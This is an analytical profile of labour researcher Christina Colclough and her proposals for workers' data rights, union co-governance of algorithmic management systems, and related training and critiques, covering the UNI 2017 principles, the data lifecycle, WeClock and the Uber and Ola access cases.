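# Christina Colclough on workers' data rights and union voice in AI governance

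## Who Christina Colclough is and the problem she works on

Christina Colclough is a labour-market researcher and adviser to trade unions who studies the effects of managing workers through data and software. She led work on digitalisation at UNI Global Union, an international body of service-sector unions, and later founded The Why Not Lab, a consultancy that trains and advises unions. She believes that data and algorithms shift power from workers to employers, and that workers can win it back only collectively, by bargaining over the systems and helping to govern them.

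### From labour research to The Why Not Lab

Colclough came to the subject from research on industrial relations. According to FAOS's *Christina Jayne Colclough*, a profile page of the employment relations centre at the University of Copenhagen, she worked there from 2001 to the end of 2007 and coordinated two projects before she began her doctorate. She interviewed workers and managers in several countries. In *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, she recalled that shop stewards, the workers who represent fellow union members at a workplace, referred to management as "they" in Britain, France and the United States, but as "we" in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands. Borrowing another researcher's image, she likens the Anglo-American and French relationship to boxing and the northern European one to dancing, in which partners sometimes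 step on each other's toes. Much of what she proposes would be easier to carry out in the northern European countries.

She moved from research into the unions, first as General Secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions, then as Head of EU Affairs at UNI Europa, and then at UNI Global Union. UNI Global Union represents 20 million people in the services sector, according to Context's *Q&A* with its general secretary. Her title there was director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade, according to Carnegie Council's *Christina J. Colclough* and World Economic Forum's *Christina Colclough*. In 2017 she wrote what she describes as the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and the ethics of AI. She told Pondering AI that people looked at her and the then general secretary as if they had dropped in from another planet.

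She left the union movement to study the subject further and to set up an organisation for what she calls an "alternative voice". That organisation, the Why Not Lab, was running by 3 September 2020, when the magazine Social Europe published Colclough's *Workers' rights* (2020) with a note naming her as the Lab's founder. The note describes the Lab as a consultancy that works exclusively for progressive organisations, trade unions, public services and governments. That description excludes private employers and technology vendors as clients, though she has given talks to both. One of the Lab's commissions was Colclough's *Digitalisation*, a guide for Public Services International, the federation of public-sector unions, which covers topics from procurement and trade rules to health care and smart cities. She writes as an advocate for one side, and a fair part of her evidence is what unionists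 and managers have told her.

### Her advisory posts

Colclough sits, or has sat, on several international bodies that discuss AI. They publish advice, which governments and companies may ignore, and none of them can impose a rule on any workplace.

The most recent biography, *Christina COLCLOUGH* from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), lists three of the posts as current, on a page that also includes work of hers from November 2025. One is in the OECD's network of AI experts, which advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's profile, *Christina Colclough*, lists her as a trade-union participant in its expert group on AI risk and accountability. Another post is with UNESCO's Women4EthicalAI, a platform of women experts who press for equal representation in the design and use of AI.

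She is also a board member of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation, according to CNAS's *Terah Lyons*. Its board gives strategic guidance, and the organisation issues recommendations and guidelines. She joined in the same round as executives from Google DeepMind and IBM, before the board changed its chair in 2026. In the Partnership's announcement, she said she hoped to explore ways of using AI that benefit "both management and workers".

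The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, lists Colclough as a former member of the advisory board of its AI and Equality Initiative, which convenes public discussions. She also sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments launched in 2020 to bring experts together on AI policy. OECD's *Christina Jayne Colclough*, a speaker's biography for a 2021 conference, lists that seat as current, but she spoke of it in the past tense in the podcast, which she recorded after the release of ChatGPT. The OECD's profile still carries the older text. In July 2024 the partnership and the OECD agreed to combine their AI work under the partnership's name, with the OECD as host, and the OECD's AI website now houses the partnership's reports.

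Those reports suggest how small the union presence was. The Future of Work Working Group, the part of the partnership closest to her subject, had 34 experts in 2021, according to its page: 25 from science, seven from industry, one from government and one from a trade union. In its first months the group gathered 53 cases of AI use in companies and concluded, among other things, that industry needed more dialogue with unions and employers' associations. Colclough would agree, but no public record connects her to the finding.

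Colclough is modest about her influence. In Carnegie Council's *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020), the ethicist Wendell Wallach asked her whether companies and AI researchers listened to her. She answered that people at the OECD, the United Nations and the Global Partnership tend to think "it's her again", and that she was not sure how much of what she says "actually shifts something inside them".

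### Technology as a choice

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops along its own path and that people can only adapt to it. Colclough has argued against it for as long as she has worked on data. In the Carnegie Council conversation, she said that talk of robots coming treats them "as if it's a civilization greater than ours". Her guide for public-service unions opens with the idea that digital technology is not inherently good or evil, and that its effects depend on the rules around it.

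She also argues that the belief sustains itself. Consultants promise productivity, a company buys a system because its competitors have bought one, and the product's complexity discourages anyone from checking the promise. She points out that productivity growth slowed during the years when companies adopted digital tools on a massive scale. The slowdown gives buyers reason to ask for evidence, although it doesn't show that the tools failed, since nobody knows what growth would have been without them.

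Critics who hear this often call her a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. She replies, "Thank you, that's a great compliment", because she says the Luddites wanted the technology but wanted it introduced differently. Many historians do think the Luddites were fighting over wages and the quality of work rather than machines as such, but saying they wanted the machines is a generous interpretation. Colclough calls herself a technological optimist who is very critical of the present course.

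The same outlook governs what she says about job losses. She complained in 2020 that people had "grossly misrepresented" a study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, and she had a point. They estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, but they were describing what machines could do, not forecasting unemployment. When a later figure of 300 million lost jobs circulated, she answered that "we surely only lose what we let get lost". She does not deny that jobs go. *Digitalisation* reports a Dutch union's count of 1,500 mostly lower-skilled jobs cut, out of 15,000, after legal services went digital, and it calls for a "people plan" under which employers who bring in disruptive technology must also pay for retraining. This policy is stronger than her slogan, because a single company whose rivals automate may have little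 real choice, a pressure she herself describes. Her argument that job losses are not inevitable therefore needs rules that bind all competitors at once.

### Algorithmic management and the law around it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, score, schedule, hire, discipline or dismiss workers. The legal scholars Collins and Atkinson use the term but warn that it can mislead, because human managers also use algorithms, for instance to rank applicants or select people for redundancy. EFF, the American digital-rights group, cites a European Trade Union Confederation manual according to which 79 percent of European firms use some form of algorithmic management, which could be anything from a rota program to automated dismissal.

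Colclough prefers "algorithmic systems", a wider term for any data-driven tool that processes workers' data and affects their conditions, with or without machine learning. An employer then cannot escape scrutiny by saying that a tool is not really AI. But the term also covers trivial tools, so somebody has to separate them from the dangerous ones.

She worries most about the inferences these systems draw, which are profiles, scores or predictions about a person derived from data. The number of parcels a worker packed on Tuesday is data, while a rating of that worker as a likely low performer, or as someone about to resign, is an inference. It may be wrong even when every number it is based on is correct.

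A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer, or an employers' association, that sets pay and working conditions. The two sides reach it through collective bargaining and renegotiate it every few years. It can also cover surveillance, and Colclough calls it the best accountability mechanism there is.

The other protection is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, have errors corrected, sometimes have data deleted, and object to certain uses. A worker or a union can complain to the national data authority. *Workers' rights* adds that these rights also cover inferences that allow someone to identify the person. Workers outside Europe often have less protection. In 2020 Colclough gave the examples of Australia and Thailand, whose laws left employees out, and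 California, whose partial exemption for workers' data has since lapsed.

### The argument from unequal power

Colclough states the problem most fully in *Towards Workers' Data Collectives* (2020), an essay she wrote as the pandemic sent office workers home and employers looked for software to monitor them. The essay begins with data collection that workers cannot see. Some monitoring products take periodic screenshots, log keystrokes or track location, and some can do so covertly. Even in Europe, she told Pondering AI, workers say they do not know which tools their employer uses, although the GDPR obliges the employer to tell them. Her account is anecdotal, but it is consistent with a 2020 survey by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, in which more than two-thirds of the member organisations said they had no part in assessing the digital technologies at their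 workplaces.

Managers may also understand little about these systems. People who know the market have told Colclough that companies buy between 90 and 96 percent of their AI systems from outside vendors. The IT department buys the product and the personnel department uses it, but neither takes responsibility for checking it, which she calls "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that his managers had no time to learn to govern the tools because a new one arrived every four months on average. This complicates her picture of an informed employer and an uninformed worker, since some of the power has passed to the vendor. Workers are still scored, even if no one at the company understands the score.

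The systems draw inferences from the data, and those inferences feed into decisions about people. Colclough's examples include hiring, promotion, firing, shift patterns, and pay where it depends on performance metrics. A Fairwork report on Amazon's British warehouses, which the Global Partnership's working group published, describes workers who must keep up a pace that an algorithm sets, do not really know how it is calculated, and risk discipline for missing it. The effects can start before someone has a job. Colclough cites research which found that Facebook's own algorithm shaped who saw an advertisement even when the advertiser tried to reach everybody. People who never see a vacancy cannot complain about being left out, because they do not know it existed.

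Colclough's argument depends most on her next claim, that inferences affect "people like you", including people not yet born. This happens through ordinary statistics. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on the records of its past staff, and the records show that employees with long commutes tended to quit early. The tool will give a lower score to the next applicant who lives far away, though she gave the company none of those records and may intend to stay for twenty years. If one former employee withdraws his file, she is no better off, because the pattern remains in the others.

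Individual consent fails because a worker whose job depends on agreeing is not free to refuse, and because one worker's agreement affects others who were not asked. The law largely supports her on the first point. She writes that the GDPR plainly rules out consent as a basis for processing employees' data, which is slightly stronger than the text. Under a recital, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and data protection authorities applied this to most employment. But employers seldom need consent, because the regulation also lets them process data to carry out a contract or pursue a legitimate interest. A worker's refusal may therefore change nothing.

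Individual rights have a similar limit. An access request shows a worker only her own file, but to detect discrimination she would need to compare it with everyone else's. Colclough therefore concludes that workers need rights they can use together.

Colclough sometimes overstates the contrast between laws that protect individuals and collective remedies. The GDPR allows non-profit bodies to act for individuals, and lets countries and collective agreements set more specific rules for employment. Discrimination law already compares groups. Colclough herself urges unions to coordinate their members' access requests, which is a collective use of individual rights.

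The failure of individual rights also doesn't mean that a union should be the one to step in. A regulator with powers of inspection could look at the whole pattern too, and Colclough also wants stronger regulators. She argues for unions because workers elect their shop stewards and can challenge them. That is true of employees, but the rejected applicant with the long commute can't vote for a shop steward, even though the argument about "people like you" is about people in her position.

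Colclough herself raises a more practical difficulty. When she asks a room of wage earners which of them are workers, seldom more than 70 percent raise their hands. She thinks this explains much of the decline of trade unions. It also means that some of the people her collective remedy is meant for don't believe it concerns them.

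## The 2017 principles for workers' data and the collective control she built on them

Colclough's collective remedy began as a list of demands for unions to take into negotiations. In *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection*, the federation UNI Global Union demanded that workers and their union representatives have the right to "access, influence, edit and delete" the data that employers collect on them, and broke this demand into ten points.

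The document names no author. Colclough's OECD profile credits her with writing the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights, which matches her own account, so the text is probably both her work and the federation's policy.

The web page for UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy* (2017) is stamped "11.02.17", which almost certainly means 2 November 2017, about half a year before the GDPR took effect. Most Europeans would read the stamp as 11 February, but the document's sources include Opinion 2/2017, advice on data processing at work that the EU's data protection authorities adopted on 8 June 2017, according to National Law Review. Unions still circulate the principles. The Portuguese union Sindetelco had a translation, UNI Global Union's *10 principais princípios para a proteção e privacidade dos dados dos trabalhadores* (2026), on its website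 in May 2026.

### What the principles demand

Three of the ten principles (1, 4 and 6) would let workers ask for the data an employer holds on them, learn who receives it, and get an explanation when management bases an important decision on data. The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions covers those that software makes alone, whereas UNI's right of explanation would also apply when a manager uses a software-generated score to decide. It also covers recruitment, so it would help rejected applicants, who have no shop steward. UNI would give union representatives only the personal data they need to represent workers or supervise an agreement. This limit would help a member who doesn't want her steward to read her sick notes, but it is hard to reconcile with the opening demand that representatives can edit and delete data.

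Principles 3, 5, 7 and 8 restrict data collection. Employers may collect only what a stated purpose requires, must respect human rights conventions, and may introduce location trackers only when necessary and never for continuous monitoring. Principle 7 is confusing because, according to its heading, biometric data, such as fingerprints, and personally identifiable information "must be exempt", but the text beneath allows employers to process biometric data if no less intrusive means exist and safeguards are in place. A negotiator who read only the headings might ask for a ban that UNI did not propose. The text adds little to the GDPR, which already prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

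Other demands go well beyond European law. UNI rules out consent as a legal basis for processing data at work. The EU authorities consider consent "highly unlikely" to be valid unless employees can refuse without adverse consequences, according to the summary *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018), but UNI makes no exception. UNI's rule changes little in Europe, where employers seldom need consent, but it would matter more in countries where employers rely on signed consent forms to process data.

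UNI also wants workers to be able to take their ratings from one platform to another. A driver with 4.9 stars after five years on one app starts with no rating on the next, which makes it harder for her to leave. The GDPR lets people move data that they have provided themselves, but ratings come from customers. Transferring ratings would also be difficult because platforms use different scales and a ranking means little outside the group it ranks. If ratings could be moved, a new platform could also insist on seeing the bad ones.

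The boldest demand, in principle 2, is a veto. Employers must tell workers about monitoring technology before introducing it, and must assess its effect on privacy if the risk is high. Workers who suspect that the technology violates their privacy or dignity can call for a veto, which lasts until the employer proves in writing that the technology does not do so and the workers approve. Under the GDPR, employers must make the assessment and, where appropriate, seek workers' views, but they can go ahead over workers' objections. UNI did not specify who casts the veto or who decides when the employer and workers disagree about the proof. In Germany, elected works councils fill the first role, through a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees, and an arbitration board settles disputes.

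The last two principles set out institutions for carrying out the demands. Principle 9 calls for a data governance body that includes trained shop stewards, an idea Colclough later developed into co-governance. Principle 10 calls for all of this to be written into a collective agreement. If there is no collective bargaining, the employer should still set up the governance body. This fallback is weak because an employer without a union could choose the people who are supposed to check it.

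Three years after the 2017 principles, Colclough wrote that there were still very few collective agreements with specific articles on workers' data rights. UNI had also said in the principles that it was working with the engineering association IEEE on a global standard for how employers govern workers' data. IEEE (2021) published a standard on that subject, but it does not cover certification.

### The companion principles on AI

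UNI Global Union's page for a second list, *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has the same date. The full Spanish version, *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, refers back to the data principles and adds a right to have a human review an algorithm's decision. An "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, would log what a system decided and why. People would stay in command of machines and legally responsible for them. Other principles cover bias, sharing the economic gains, retraining, global governance and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

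In a much stranger proposal, UNI suggested building an algorithm called "8798" into AI systems to reflect the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), including numbers 87 and 98, which protect the rights to organise and to bargain. A system that failed the check would have to shut down. UNI did not explain how software would recognise a violation of the right to organise.

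The list gave unions a position to argue from when the OECD drafted its first recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019. Colclough said in a UNI Global Union statement that she was proud to have taken part in that work. Under the recommendation, unions are recognised as stakeholders and governments should use "social dialogue" to make the transition fair, but unions do not get a veto.

### The data lifecycle

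In 2020 Colclough reorganised the demands around the four stages of her data lifecycle at work: collection, analysis, storage and off-boarding. A union can bargain over each stage. Off-boarding is her term for data leaving the employer's use through deletion, sale or transfer.

A delivery company might fit a driver's van with a tracker that records its position and the time every few seconds. At the collection stage, Colclough wants the company to tell the driver and the shop steward about the tracker, and wants them to have the right to reject it or accept it with limits. She told Pondering AI that an agreement might stop such devices from collecting data after working hours and bar the company from using the data to evaluate employees.

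At the analysis stage, software turns the positions into stops and delays, and perhaps into a rating. A driver who helps elderly customers carry parcels upstairs may appear slow. Colclough demands that workers be able to see such inferences and correct, block or delete them. She wants to close a gap in the law, although she accepts that the GDPR already covers inferences that identify a person. Correcting a prediction is harder than correcting a wrong address, because nobody can prove that a driver will not resign next year. The right to block is more useful, since it stops the company from acting on the prediction whether or not it is true.

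The company or its software vendor then stores the data, possibly in another country. Colclough feared that trade negotiations in and around the World Trade Organization would stop governments from requiring local storage, and that data would move to wherever privacy protection was weakest. She wanted unions to secure workers' access and control through national law or collective agreements before that happened.

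Finally, the company may delete the trace, pass it to a new vendor or sell it, perhaps together with the rating. The union should know what data leaves the company and who gets it, and should be able to object to the transfer or even block it. It should also have the right to request deletion once the data has served its original purpose. The GDPR already supports deletion in that case, but it gives a union no general power to stop a sale.

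*The Data Lifecycle at Work* (Public Services International, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Colclough, 2025) revised the scheme by adding a stage for data access and merging storage with off-boarding. It also warned that data can move between stages in any order. The new stage fills a gap, because a colleague or an outside vendor can misuse the driver's trace without anyone selling it. The guide is also firmer, saying that workers should have the "deciding say" on who sees information about them and that unions should seek to prohibit its sale. It is looser than the 2017 principles in one respect, since it allows that workers may consent to some uses of their data and object to others.

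The guide includes an exercise about a compulsory app on workers' own phones. The app handles shift changes and sick leave, and logs working time by checking people in and out within five metres of the entrance. It stores the data on an Amazon server in India. The suggested demands include that workers need not use a private phone, that the data stay in the country where they work, and that the app not calculate working time automatically. With automatic calculation, a hospital worker who helps a patient to a car would lose paid minutes. The guide doesn't mention that satellite positioning on a phone is often accurate only to about five metres, so the app might clock out someone who never left the building.

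Colclough also proposed ways for unions to use existing law. They can claim a role in the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. She helped the British union Prospect produce a data protection toolkit for its representatives, which the Institute for the Future of Work announced in December 2020 (IFOW, 2020). Unions can also coordinate workers' access requests. Comparing two hundred drivers' files, for example, might show that the company rates part-timers lower. She adds that unions need lawyers and data analysts to benefit fully.

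### Workers' data collectives and WeClock

Colclough's most ambitious idea is the workers' data collective, in which workers would hold and pool their own records on pay, hours, location and commuting, along with any inferences they had obtained from employers. Members would choose a governing board and adopt statutes defining the purpose of the data. For example, a collective set up to fight wage theft could compare the hours people worked with the hours their employers paid for. The statutes would also set absolute limits, such as denying access to firms that specialise in breaking unions. A public regulator, perhaps under the ILO, would audit the collectives and settle disputes.

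She suggested starting with credit unions, financial cooperatives that already owe their members a duty of care and hold sensitive data about them. A 2019 white paper she co-wrote called it "technically and legally straightforward" for credit unions to hold copies of all their members' data. But in the 2020 essay she says the legal structures for pooling data are not really in place, which seems the sounder judgement.

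The statutes may allow the collective to sell datasets for its members' benefit, although Colclough objects elsewhere to the trade in workers' data. Patterns in the pooled data would also reveal something about workers who never joined, so her argument about "people like you" applies to a union's database as much as to an employer's. A vote among members would give those workers no say, and the essay does not solve this problem.

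WeClock was a small practical step in this direction. According to FAOS, Colclough's team developed the app at the Young Workers Lab, a research project she led. Dan Calacci of the MIT Media Lab, who helped create it, told Internet Health Report (2022) that it uses a phone's sensors to record things like location, steps and app use, and that workers can add surveys and work logs. They can share the results with colleagues and organisers. People who cannot take a phone into work can use an Apple Watch version.

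WeClock's documented uses are modest. Calacci mentions a few pilots with American unions and a workshop in which union leaders in the Global South were collecting locations and hours as evidence of wage theft. Colclough describes a New York trial in which Calacci used the data to show how often workers came within six feet of each other on the same day, a rough measure of their exposure to Covid-19. Neither reports that a union used WeClock to win a pay claim or an agreement. Calacci also says workers and organisers find the data really hard to analyse.

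A simpler tool of Calacci's gives better evidence that pooling data can work. In 2020 the shopping delivery app Shipt replaced a transparent pay formula with an opaque one. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to a bot, and the combined data from hundreds of them showed that the change had cut pay significantly for 41 percent of those in the study, which no single worker could have established. The bot addressed one question workers already had, whereas WeClock collects many kinds of data and organisers have to work out what to ask of it.

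### Do data rights distract unions?

In *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) compared the enthusiasm for data rights with what British unions told them. They reviewed six union documents from 2018 to 2021 and interviewed senior officials from 15 unions during 2021. They deliberately left out platform work. They cite Colclough on co-governance and for the claim that workers need new data rights.

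The officials valued data rights most when they could write them into collective agreements, as principle 10 recommends, and some had done so. The Communication Workers Union accepted a scanning system at Royal Mail on condition that the company did not link the data to pay. Unison and Prospect reached an agreement with the Environment Agency on surveillance in engineers' vans, a case similar to the driver's location trace. But the transport union TSSA, which had prevented some uses of vehicle trackers, could not get agreements on body-worn cameras. An official of the Communication Workers Union pointed out that such agreements are not legally binding in Britain, so an employer can drop one that no longer suits it.

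Dencik and colleagues conclude that data rights can distract unions from building the power they need to enforce anything. Data rights may also make oppressive technology look legitimate, because a union that negotiates the terms of a tracker has accepted its use. One official said of joint governance that "by being involved in it, you are sort of sanctioning its use", but added that taking part might give unions better control from the start.

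The interviews show that union officials see this danger, but they do not show that it has happened. The researchers did not compare unions that pursued data rights with unions that put the effort into recruitment or strikes, and they found some of their interviewees through existing contacts. Colclough can also reply that she has never offered data rights as a substitute for bargaining. She told Pondering AI that data protection laws rest on the individual, while the response has to be collective. The criticism still exposes a weakness in the principles, because a right to negotiate over data is worth little in a workplace without a union, where workers cannot negotiate over anything.

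### What Uber and Ola drivers gained

In *Data Laws at Work*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal (2025) examined a case similar to Colclough's coordinated access request. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR with the help of a union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. Three Ola drivers wanted to see the "fraud probability score" and other profiles behind their dismissals. Eight Uber drivers asked how the company allocated rides and set pay.

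The drivers won on appeal in Amsterdam in 2023. The court rejected the companies' trade-secrets defence and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind its automated decisions. But the victories changed little. Ola's data were hard to interpret, and its rules had changed in the three years since the drivers filed. Uber paid a penalty but had still not supplied adequate information when Dubal wrote. Access requests did help some drivers get their jobs back, and the evidence of tight control supports drivers' claims to employee status, but the companies kept the systems they had used to set drivers' pay and dismiss them.

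Some of this is a failure of enforcement, which heavier fines might fix. Dubal's deeper objection would remain even if companies complied. These systems rate workers against each other and keep adjusting, so there may be no stable rule for a worker to learn. James Farrar, a former Uber driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, told her, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes". It may also be legal for software to pay two drivers differently for the same work, as long as both earn the minimum wage and the difference does not follow sex, race or another protected trait. Dubal therefore wants legislators to ban harmful practices instead of only requiring companies to reveal them.

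This is a serious problem for coordinated access requests, because the drivers acted together and had expert help. It counts less against the rest of Colclough's programme, because the drivers had information but no veto, no collective agreement and no part in governing the system. Workers with a veto would also have to keep up with a changing system, since UNI wanted employers to inform them of every change to a monitoring system, and some systems change daily.

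Several legal scholars share Colclough's view that the remedy has to be collective. In *From access to understanding*, Calacci and Stein (2023) argue that rules on workplace data are now mainly rules on working conditions, so workers should negotiate them like other terms of employment. Calacci helped build WeClock and is therefore not an independent judge of Colclough's ideas, but others without that tie agree. Dencik and colleagues' literature review cites Adrián Todolí-Signes, who calls for collective governance of data protection, and Halefom Abraha, who finds that the GDPR's focus on individuals fits workers' interests badly. Abraha also warns that consultation during an impact assessment depends on the employer's willingness, which is a reason to prefer UNI's veto to the GDPR's weaker duty to consult.

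These are mostly arguments about what the law should be. The same review also covers empirical studies. In one, Virginia Doellgast and colleagues found that workers in Germany and Norway were better able to shape or resist such technology because they had strong unions and a legal right to a say in management decisions. Strong unions can also bargain for the kind of ban that Dubal wants from legislators. The Royal Mail agreement, for example, prohibits scanning data from affecting pay, and this protects workers however often the software changes, as long as the employer honours the agreement.

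## The co-governance guide and the training of union negotiators

The Royal Mail agreement settled one use of one system. Colclough also wants a permanent arrangement called co-governance, in which managers and worker representatives assess each system together before the employer introduces it and keep checking it afterwards. She published the model in 2020 alongside the data lifecycle, and later turned it into a list of questions for shop stewards to take into meetings.

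### The model and her reasons for it

Before a system goes live, the two sides ask what it is for, what data its makers trained it on and which workers it might harm. If someone calls it fair, they ask who it is fair to. Once the system is running, they check whether it does what the employer bought it to do and whether it discriminates in ways nobody expected. Fixing a problem may involve a trade-off, since a less biased rota may also be less efficient, so the two sides negotiate. They also log what they predicted and what happened, so that there is a record if, for example, a manager promised that a system would not add to anyone's workload. In her guide for public-service unions, Colclough says that the log lets people learn from past systems, check legal compliance and hold managers to account.

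Her first reason for involving workers is that "no employer can assess fairness unilaterally". An employer may think a rota is fair because every carer makes the same number of visits, while a carer with twice as far to travel thinks it unfair. An auditor can measure visits and travel but cannot settle which matters more. Workers may also disagree among themselves, and a shop steward then has to choose between them.

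Her second reason is that managers often do not understand what they have bought. In training material for Public Services International (PSI), Johnston and Colclough (2023) call it a "dangerous assumption" that managers do.

The third reason is that audits without workers miss harms. The best evidence comes from *Digitisation in the public sector*, a report Colclough wrote in 2023 for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. One interviewee dismissed an equality impact assessment because it did not break down the staff facing redeployment by gender, disability or caring duties. A competent outside auditor could have fixed that. Another interviewee had trained colleagues in workarounds. "Sometimes we need to lie to the system," the interviewee said, because otherwise a case would not move to the next stage. This example supports Colclough's argument better, because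 an auditor who read only the software's records would see cases progressing normally.

### From a model to 27 questions

The list in the TUC report has 19 questions in seven themes. PSI's training material from the same year gives the number as 21 in one place and 19 in another. The *Co-Governance Guide* (Public Services International, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Colclough, 2025) has 27 questions in eight themes.

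| Theme | What workers ask management |
|---|---|
| Transparency, tenders and supplier contracts | Which systems affect workers, what each is for, who made it, and whether management consulted the union |
| Responsibility | Which managers are responsible for each system, and whether they can explain it |
| Harms and benefits | Whether management assessed the effects beforehand, with workers, and will do so again |
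| Data protection and rights | Whether the handling of data is lawful, and what happens to workers' rights if data go abroad |
| Right of redress | How workers can challenge decisions that an algorithm helped to make |
| System adjustments | What the supplier must do if the system fails or causes harm, and who logs the changes |
| Training, skills and competencies | What workers and managers need to learn, and what help displaced workers get |
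| Co-governance | How workers will stay involved, how both sides will share the gains, and whether there will be a whistleblower system |

Workers first cross off any question that the law or an existing agreement already answers. If a manager cannot answer one of the remaining questions, they agree on a deadline. The 2025 guide adds a question about sharing the gains through training, shorter hours or higher pay. It also drops a useful question from the earlier list, about how management monitors for work intensification and deskilling. The new guide mentions neither, and instead has workers ask what improvements management expects. Negotiators would do well to put the old question back.

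Negotiators can use the answers to the guide's questions to draft a collective agreement. The guide's example starts with the question of who designed and owns a system and who its developers and vendors are. The resulting clause requires management to tell all workers, before introducing digital technology, which developers or suppliers have access to their personal data. The clause adds a deadline, but it is narrower than the question because an employer need not name a vendor that has no access to that data.

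In a second example from the TUC report, a question about how workers can challenge decisions becomes a right to seek redress without negative repercussions. The protection against retaliation is a gain, but the clause leaves out who hears the challenge and how quickly, which the question was about.

### A scheduling system for homecare workers

Johnston and Colclough invented a scheduling system for people who care for clients at home. Its main purpose is to increase the number of clients per worker, and its second is to improve client satisfaction. It uses records of past routes and satisfaction ratings to match efficient routes with client "preferences". Johnston and Colclough expect more stress and less time per client. They also expect bias against carers from less represented groups, who might get the worst hours and the sickest clients because the system treats those clients' satisfaction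 as less important.

Suppose a carer makes eight visits in an eight-hour shift and spends 15 minutes travelling to each, which leaves 45 minutes per visit. The new system cuts travel to ten minutes but raises the number of visits to ten, which leaves 38 minutes. The time saved on travel covers only part of the increase, so each client loses seven minutes of care. A steward who asks what the system is for may hear only about better routes. If she also asks what effect management predicts on working conditions, and has the answer logged, she can compare the 38 minutes with the time carers need. If visits still take 45 minutes, the carers will work 70 minutes past the end of the shift, perhaps without pay.

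Negotiators can next ask whether the responsible manager can explain the software's instructions and training data. The answer should show what "preferences" means. A client may want a carer who speaks her language, or a woman to help her wash, and an employer can often respect such wishes. Another client may give low ratings to every black carer. If the software learns from those ratings, it will send black carers elsewhere even though it contains no rule about race. The guide's question about discrimination law matters here because an employer generally cannot excuse racial discrimination by citing customers' wishes.

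The steward also needs to know what the supplier's contract allows. If only the vendor can change how much weight the software gives to ratings, the employer may sign an agreement that it cannot carry out. A clause that deals with these problems might read:

> Before the system goes live, management and the union will agree on a minimum length for each type of visit and a maximum number of visits per shift. The system may match carers to clients by language, skills and the need for same-sex personal care, but it may not use clients' ratings of carers. Every three months, management will give the union figures on visit lengths, unsocial hours and clients' care needs, broken down by carers' gender, age and ethnicity where the groups are large enough to protect privacy. If the system breaks the limits, or the figures show a difference that management cannot justify, management will return to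 the previous rota until both sides agree on a correction.

### Training the negotiators

Few stewards could draft such a clause without help. PSI's Our Digital Future was a three-year project to train them and their unions. In 2021, PSI trained "digital rights organisers", union experts who would advise others in their region. In 2022, union leaders attended workshops on their unions' role in digital change. In 2023, PSI trained negotiators, including union officers and shop stewards. Sessions for the Caribbean, North America and Europe took place in January and February.

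The negotiators learned to use the co-governance questions together with a data-rights tool and worksheet that cover an employer's systems, data sources, profiling and outside access. Johnston and Colclough advise them to write down the answers they expect before they meet management, then compare these with the answers they get. They also suggest bringing in the technical experts and the people who negotiated the supplier's contract, because a steward's usual contact often doesn't know the answers.

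PSI's third resource is the Digital Bargaining Hub, an open database where negotiators can look up contract language by theme, country, union or sector. It had seven themes and 24 sub-themes in 2023, and later eight and 28, according to Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*. The Hub includes laws, union guidance and clauses that unions have only proposed, although Johnston and Colclough introduce it as a "treasure trove" of language that unions have already negotiated. A negotiator should therefore check that a clause was agreed before telling an employer that others have accepted it.

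PSI's training material gives no participant numbers, and there appears to be no public evaluation of whether the people PSI trained won better agreements. The evidence on the guide is anecdotal. In the TUC report, Colclough writes that managers were hesitant at first when workplace representatives used the guide, probably because the managers did not know all the answers. She does not describe any resulting agreement.

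### The TUC interviews

For the TUC report, Colclough interviewed trade unions and workplace representatives in late 2022 and also did desk research. She does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, and she reports no interviews with senior managers or vendors. The interviews covered systems such as Universal Credit, which handles welfare benefits, and the Common Platform, a case-management system for the criminal courts.

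The interviewees said faulty software made staff record the same work both on the system and on paper. New recruits learned from online videos and made mistakes because they did not yet know the workarounds. A court legal adviser said the system changed the adviser's entries and flagged people as suicidal when they were not. Another interviewee said working groups existed "to give the impression they are listening". Interviewees thought their local managers had little say. But they accepted that the aim of the Common Platform was sensible and that both systems had improved.

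These accounts show that staff knew about faults that the people in charge had not fixed. They don't show how much of the damage came from software, because the same services were also going through pay restraint, staff cuts and office closures. The interviewees also did not propose Colclough's remedy. She notes that they did not directly mention governance over the life of a system or raise data protection as a concern, which she explains by saying that "we don't know what we don't know". That is plausible, but it also means that involving workers does not guarantee that anyone will spot a data problem.

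Colclough recommends a governance body of managers, users of the system and representatives of the people it affects. The body would log its decisions, handle complaints and have the final say on technical changes. This goes further than the 2020 model, in which shop stewards took part in evaluations. She also reports that some unions are discussing "digital representatives" who, like safety representatives, would have legal rights to inspect the workplace, investigate complaints and train on paid time.

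### Does involving workers improve results?

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, though some worried about job losses. Training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers.

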